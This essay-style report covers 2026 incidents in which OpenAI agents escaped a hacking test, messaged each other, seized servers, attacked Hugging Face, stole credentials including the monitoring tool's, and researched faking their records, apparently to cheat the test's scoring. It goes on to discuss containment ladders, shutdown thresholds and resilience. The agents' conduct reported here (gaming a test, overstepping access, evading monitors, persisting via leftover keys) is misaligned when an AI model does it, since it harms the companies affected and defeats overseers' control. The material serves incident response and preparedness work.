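| An OpenAI agent opens Australian Medicare files | June 18 | August | September 10, to the Australian government |
| OpenAI agents take over a server inside OpenAI | From June 26 | First alert June 27, full extent July 5 | July 6, to the maker of the server's software |
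| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July 11 to 13 | About July 11 by Hugging Face; traced by OpenAI on July 20 | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents break into OpenAI's cloud systems | July 19 | July 19 | August |

None of these was a takeover attempt. The best evidence about motive comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, the hacking test described earlier, and some of the tasks were impossible. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat.

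Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in a personal capacity that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Commenters disputed this, and there is no scale for checking it. An attacker's motive matters for response time mostly because it affects how hard the attacker tries to hide. Some of the agents researched ways to fake their own records, but they also sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and at one point overloaded a server until it failed. An AI planning a takeover would presumably be more careful, so people might take longer to notice it.

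The longest known gap in the table between an incident and its detection is for the Medicare files. OpenAI learned what had happened at least six weeks later, so it can't have stopped that agent at the time. The Australian government heard after 12 weeks. Anthropic disclosed its earliest breaches at least three months after they happened.

Prompt disclosure can speed up other people's investigations. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face the day after the July 16 announcement, as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files their agents had collected. Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced, and the companies realised they were investigating the same attack.

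### Two and a half days inside Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report puts the first leak from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on Saturday, July 11. An agent had uploaded a dataset that made a server return its own passwords and settings. At 16:07, an agent ran its first command there. By 22:43, a stolen credential had given the agents administrator rights over several groups of servers, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Defenders therefore had about six and a half hours after the first command to confine the break-in to a single server.

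Hugging Face's monitoring software, which uses AI to sort alerts, connected the signs of an attack. But it didn't mark the alert as critical, and the on-call staff weren't paged immediately, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, which draws on the *Wall Street Journal*, says the attack ended two days after it was detected. Security staff shut down the vulnerable service and cut off the agents' access, and the last recorded action came at 14:14 on July 13, nearly 58 hours after the first leak.

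Some defences worked without anyone responding. The company's main production database accepted connections only from approved addresses, so both attempts to get in failed. Another control stopped the agents from using a proposed code change to expose more credentials from the company's build system. These barriers matter more against a fast attacker because they don't depend on how quickly someone responds to an alert.

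Luck may have helped too. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at about the same time early on July 12. METR doesn't know why, although noze reports that it suspected an outside process had ended them. The 58 hours are therefore a poor measure of how long Hugging Face would have needed if all the agents had kept running.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that investigators used AI tools to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack in hours, when this would usually take days. The company first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator examining malicious code from an attacker using it. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers, and now advises others to choose and test such a model before they need one. It has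 also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

### The warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had much longer to react than Hugging Face did. Around May 26, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. The messages continued in June.

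On June 26, agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff connected the activity to the ExploitGym test and a message board. They understood much of the problem with two weeks to spare, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

The agents kept going until they overloaded the server late on July 4. Responders discovered how far the break-in had gone only after the overload. They took the server offline, and a rebuilt one was running by 01:16 on July 6, less than five and a half hours after they had opened a security incident. OpenAI notified the maker of Artifactory that day and restarted its hacking tests on July 7. The agents regained internet access at 00:06 on July 8.

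The repair therefore held for less than 47 hours, including the time before the tests restarted. OpenAI had blocked the flaw that let the agents become administrators and restricted the requests they could make, but the agents found other flaws in the same software. In this small example, hardening gained very little time because the next route was nearly as easy as the one OpenAI had closed.

Staff elsewhere in the company had seen the message board, but the leaders of incident response didn't yet know about it or understand why it mattered. OpenAI now acknowledges that some early signs could have prompted an earlier response. Another month between the June alert and the attack might not have helped if the same people had received the same information and made the same decision.

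On July 19, OpenAI did stop the tests within hours, but the agents were faster.

| Time on July 19 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 14:43 | Agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of the machine underneath their container |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the tests |

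The agents made all of the gains in the table during the five and a half hours between the alert and the response. That response time would be respectable against a human intruder, but it left these agents enough time to get hold of the defenders' own tools.

After the tests were stopped, responders still had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had made and disable 311 storage areas used for messages. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models by July 23, but it found another copy in use and shut that down on July 29. That last shutdown came ten days after the alert, even though OpenAI owned the models and controlled the computers they ran on. An AI that had copied itself to other people's computers would presumably take longer to find.

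### Costly or impossible to reverse

Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, published two months before the attack on Hugging Face, is a plan for much worse events. It covers only incidents in which regaining control is either "extremely costly" or "impossible". People need a plan for regaining control in the first kind of incident, but only measures they take beforehand can help with the second. Some of these measures could turn an "impossible" case into an "extremely costly" one.

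*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* follows the usual order for handling a computer break-in:

1. Detection: people notice that something is wrong.
2. Verification: they establish what it is.
3. Containment: they stop the AI from spreading or acting freely, usually by cutting off something it depends on, such as data centres, networks, robots, factories or electricity.
4. Threat neutralisation: they make sure it can't start again.
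5. Recovery: they restore what the incident and the response have damaged.

Gruetzemacher focuses on the last three stages and leaves detection and verification to others. At OpenAI, the most harmful delay came between verification and containment, when staff knew roughly what the agents were doing but let the test continue.

He proposes two styles of containment. When AI systems get out of hand by accident, for instance because many of them react to one another too quickly for people to follow, he recommends circuit breakers. These are automatic cut-offs like the rules that halt stock trading during a crash. When an AI is deliberately resisting control, he recommends a ladder of increasingly severe measures, each of which stays in place until people have verified that the threat is gone. He divides both into three classes:

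| Class | Deliberate resistance | Accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Watch the system more closely and isolate it | Automatic kill switches and points where a person must approve |
| 1 | Cut networks and deny the AI computing power | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators |
| 2 | Shut down electricity and production, accepting catastrophic damage | Shutdowns across many countries at once |

His example of a Class 0 incident resembles what happened in July. A rogue agent in a data centre spreads malware through previously unknown flaws until people detect it, stop it and move later tests somewhere more secure. The real incidents also show that the two styles overlap. OpenAI's agents were working around security controls on purpose, but an automatic cut-off would have been a good way to stop them. If a rule had ended any test whose agents scanned the internal network, nobody would have had to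 make a decision on June 27.

Neutralisation may take longer than containment. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that hides pieces of itself on thousands of household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. When the program detects that people are relaxing their emergency measures, it puts the AI back together. The only sure remedy might be to replace the computers and networks or leave them switched off, and he doubts that people would do either.

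A mild version of this problem occurred in July. The agents that broke into OpenAI's cloud systems on July 19 used a different model from those that had attacked Hugging Face. They regained administrator rights with a signing key and some code that earlier agents had left on the server, which they could use whether or not the earlier agents were still running.

### Deciding to shut something down

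A company that stops a test loses some data and a few days, but cutting off a country's electricity could kill people who depend on medical equipment and would soon disrupt food and water supplies. Gruetzemacher wants extremely high confidence before anyone takes a Class 2 measure, but admits that people may be unlikely to reach it quickly.

His rule is that the damage needed to justify a class of measures should be roughly as large as the damage those measures would do. A simple calculation extends the rule to cases where people aren't sure the danger is real. If a shutdown would reliably prevent the damage, it is worth ordering when

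chance that the threat is real > cost of the shutdown ÷ damage it would prevent

Suppose a shutdown would do 60 per cent as much damage as the incident it prevents. Leaders should then wait until they are more than 60 per cent sure that the incident would otherwise happen. If they are 10 per cent sure on the first day and their confidence doubles daily, they will act on the fourth day, when they are 80 per cent sure. If emergency stocks and backup power cut the damage from the shutdown to a little under a third, they can act on the second day, when they are 20 per cent sure.

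These figures are invented, but they show how preparations that do nothing to stop an AI can still speed up a response. But leaders who respond sooner by acting when they are 20 per cent sure will be wrong four times out of five, so the preparations would also have to make those false alarms tolerable.

The same calculation makes the June decision at OpenAI look worse. Ending one test would have been such a small loss that even a small chance of a serious break-in would have justified it.

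### Two forms of resilience

Gruetzemacher divides preparations into two kinds that help at different points. One kind keeps containment possible. For example, he suggests that robots should stop working unless they regularly receive a coded authorisation from equipment that people control, with the check built into the hardware so that software can't remove it. Power stations could keep a manual shutdown that no computer can override, and restarting them could require two people on site. These measures rely on the same kind of physical and mathematical limits as RAND's proposed safeguards against superintelligence.

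Measures like these could raise the takeover threshold, and some might set a limit that no AI could overcome, however capable. But he says that experts would first need to list every condition that keeps containment possible, and he doesn't know which organisation could manage such a large project. If the experts overlooked a route, the value of blocking the others would again depend on that one.

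The other form of resilience makes an emergency shutdown survivable. Gruetzemacher's priorities are food, medicines and electricity. He thinks food is the easiest place to start because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, though he says no state has acted on their findings. He is also sceptical of existing government plans for operating through a disaster, because the public can't tell whether they would work if a whole country lost its infrastructure.

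He also expects survivable shutdowns to deter a misaligned AI. A government probably won't cut the power if it would lose half its population, and an AI could work that out. The threat would be more believable if the country could manage for a month without electricity. The threat would deter only an AI that would rather wait than risk failure.

Food stocks and backup generators are useful even if no AI ever attempts a takeover, because they also help in storms, wars and ordinary cyberattacks. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects damaging AI accidents to become routine, partly because tightly connected systems leave people little time to notice and correct an error. He thinks countries that limit the damage could eventually gain more from AI than those that develop it first. That gives governments a reason to start preparing now even if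 they doubt that takeover is possible.

### RAND's response plans and last resorts

RAND's 2025 papers deal with either organising a response or the technical means for one. According to Gruetzemacher, Somani and colleagues stress that organisations need to be ready and to coordinate with each other, and Boudreaux and colleagues argue that planning is urgent and outline how to begin. OpenAI's experience supports both points. The company had an alert, people on call and the ability to stop the test, but information about the message board hadn't reached the right leaders. It is now writing rules on which AI behaviour staff must report upwards and who can pause a system.

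Vermeer's paper on global technical options deals with an AI that has already spread around the world. Besides the internet disruption and the AI hunter mentioned earlier, he considers high-altitude nuclear explosions, whose electromagnetic pulse would disable electronics over a wide area, and "digital vermin", programs that would quickly fill computers and leave the rogue AI less computing capacity.

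| Option | Speed | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that hunts the rogue AI | Doesn't immediately cut off what the rogue AI runs on | Might escape control too | Hypothetical |
| Digital vermin | Doesn't immediately cut off what the rogue AI runs on | Would compete for the same computers | Hypothetical, and Vermeer is unsure it could compete |
| Shutting down the internet | Slows the AI, but probably doesn't stop it | Cripples essential services | A complete global shutdown would be particularly difficult |
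| Electromagnetic pulse | Could bring about a Class 2 shutdown | Catastrophic | Needs nuclear weapons and permission to use them |

Gruetzemacher made the comments on speed in the first two rows. He would use both tools to clean up after containment, because they don't remove the AI's power supply or data centres. He also thinks partially disrupting the internet might be enough to contain some systems, although a rogue AI would probably keep spreading somewhere.

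Leaders would be most reluctant to use the options in the table that might work fast, and the more precise options don't exist yet. None of them would be ready if people began preparing only after an AI had escaped.

Exercises could show how long leaders take to choose between such options. A limited search found no exercise on loss of control whose organisers published decision times. RAND's robot insurgency exercises show what participants asked for, but not whether a government would need two hours or two weeks to agree to cut a network. Companies could run a simpler test themselves. They could have an agent imitate the first steps of a break-in without warning the security staff, then record when someone notices, when someone with authority hears about it and when the run stops.

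### Hours, months and years

At both companies, agents made their most important gains within a few hours. Only measures that already exist can work in that time, such as fixed barriers, automatic cut-offs, and a person on call who is allowed to stop a run without asking anyone. A few extra months before the attack help only if someone uses them to fix problems such as a slow paging system.

Both companies took days to replace stolen credentials, rebuild servers and warn other companies. Even the smallest gain calculated earlier, about a month, would allow enough time for that work if people recognise the warning and don't have to negotiate over who is in charge. In July, OpenAI owned the agents' computers and wanted to stop the agents. Stopping an AI running in several countries could require their governments to cooperate. Gruetzemacher considers this cooperation essential but leaves it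 for later work.

Extra months matter most for jobs that take weeks to a year. A company could use them to search for leftover copies of a model, have outsiders review its defences, write rules for stopping a dangerous system and practise following them. An extra 9 to 12 months would be enough for much of this, but one month might cover only the search. OpenAI needed ten days to find and shut down the last copy of one family of models on its own computers.

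It would presumably take years to put hardware checks in every robot, set up manual shutdowns at power stations, build national food stocks, or get rival countries to agree on when to cut networks. Hardening could not plausibly gain enough time for governments to start these measures after a warning and finish them. Governments that want them have to start while the danger still looks uncertain, and may have to choose the ones that are also useful in an ordinary disaster.
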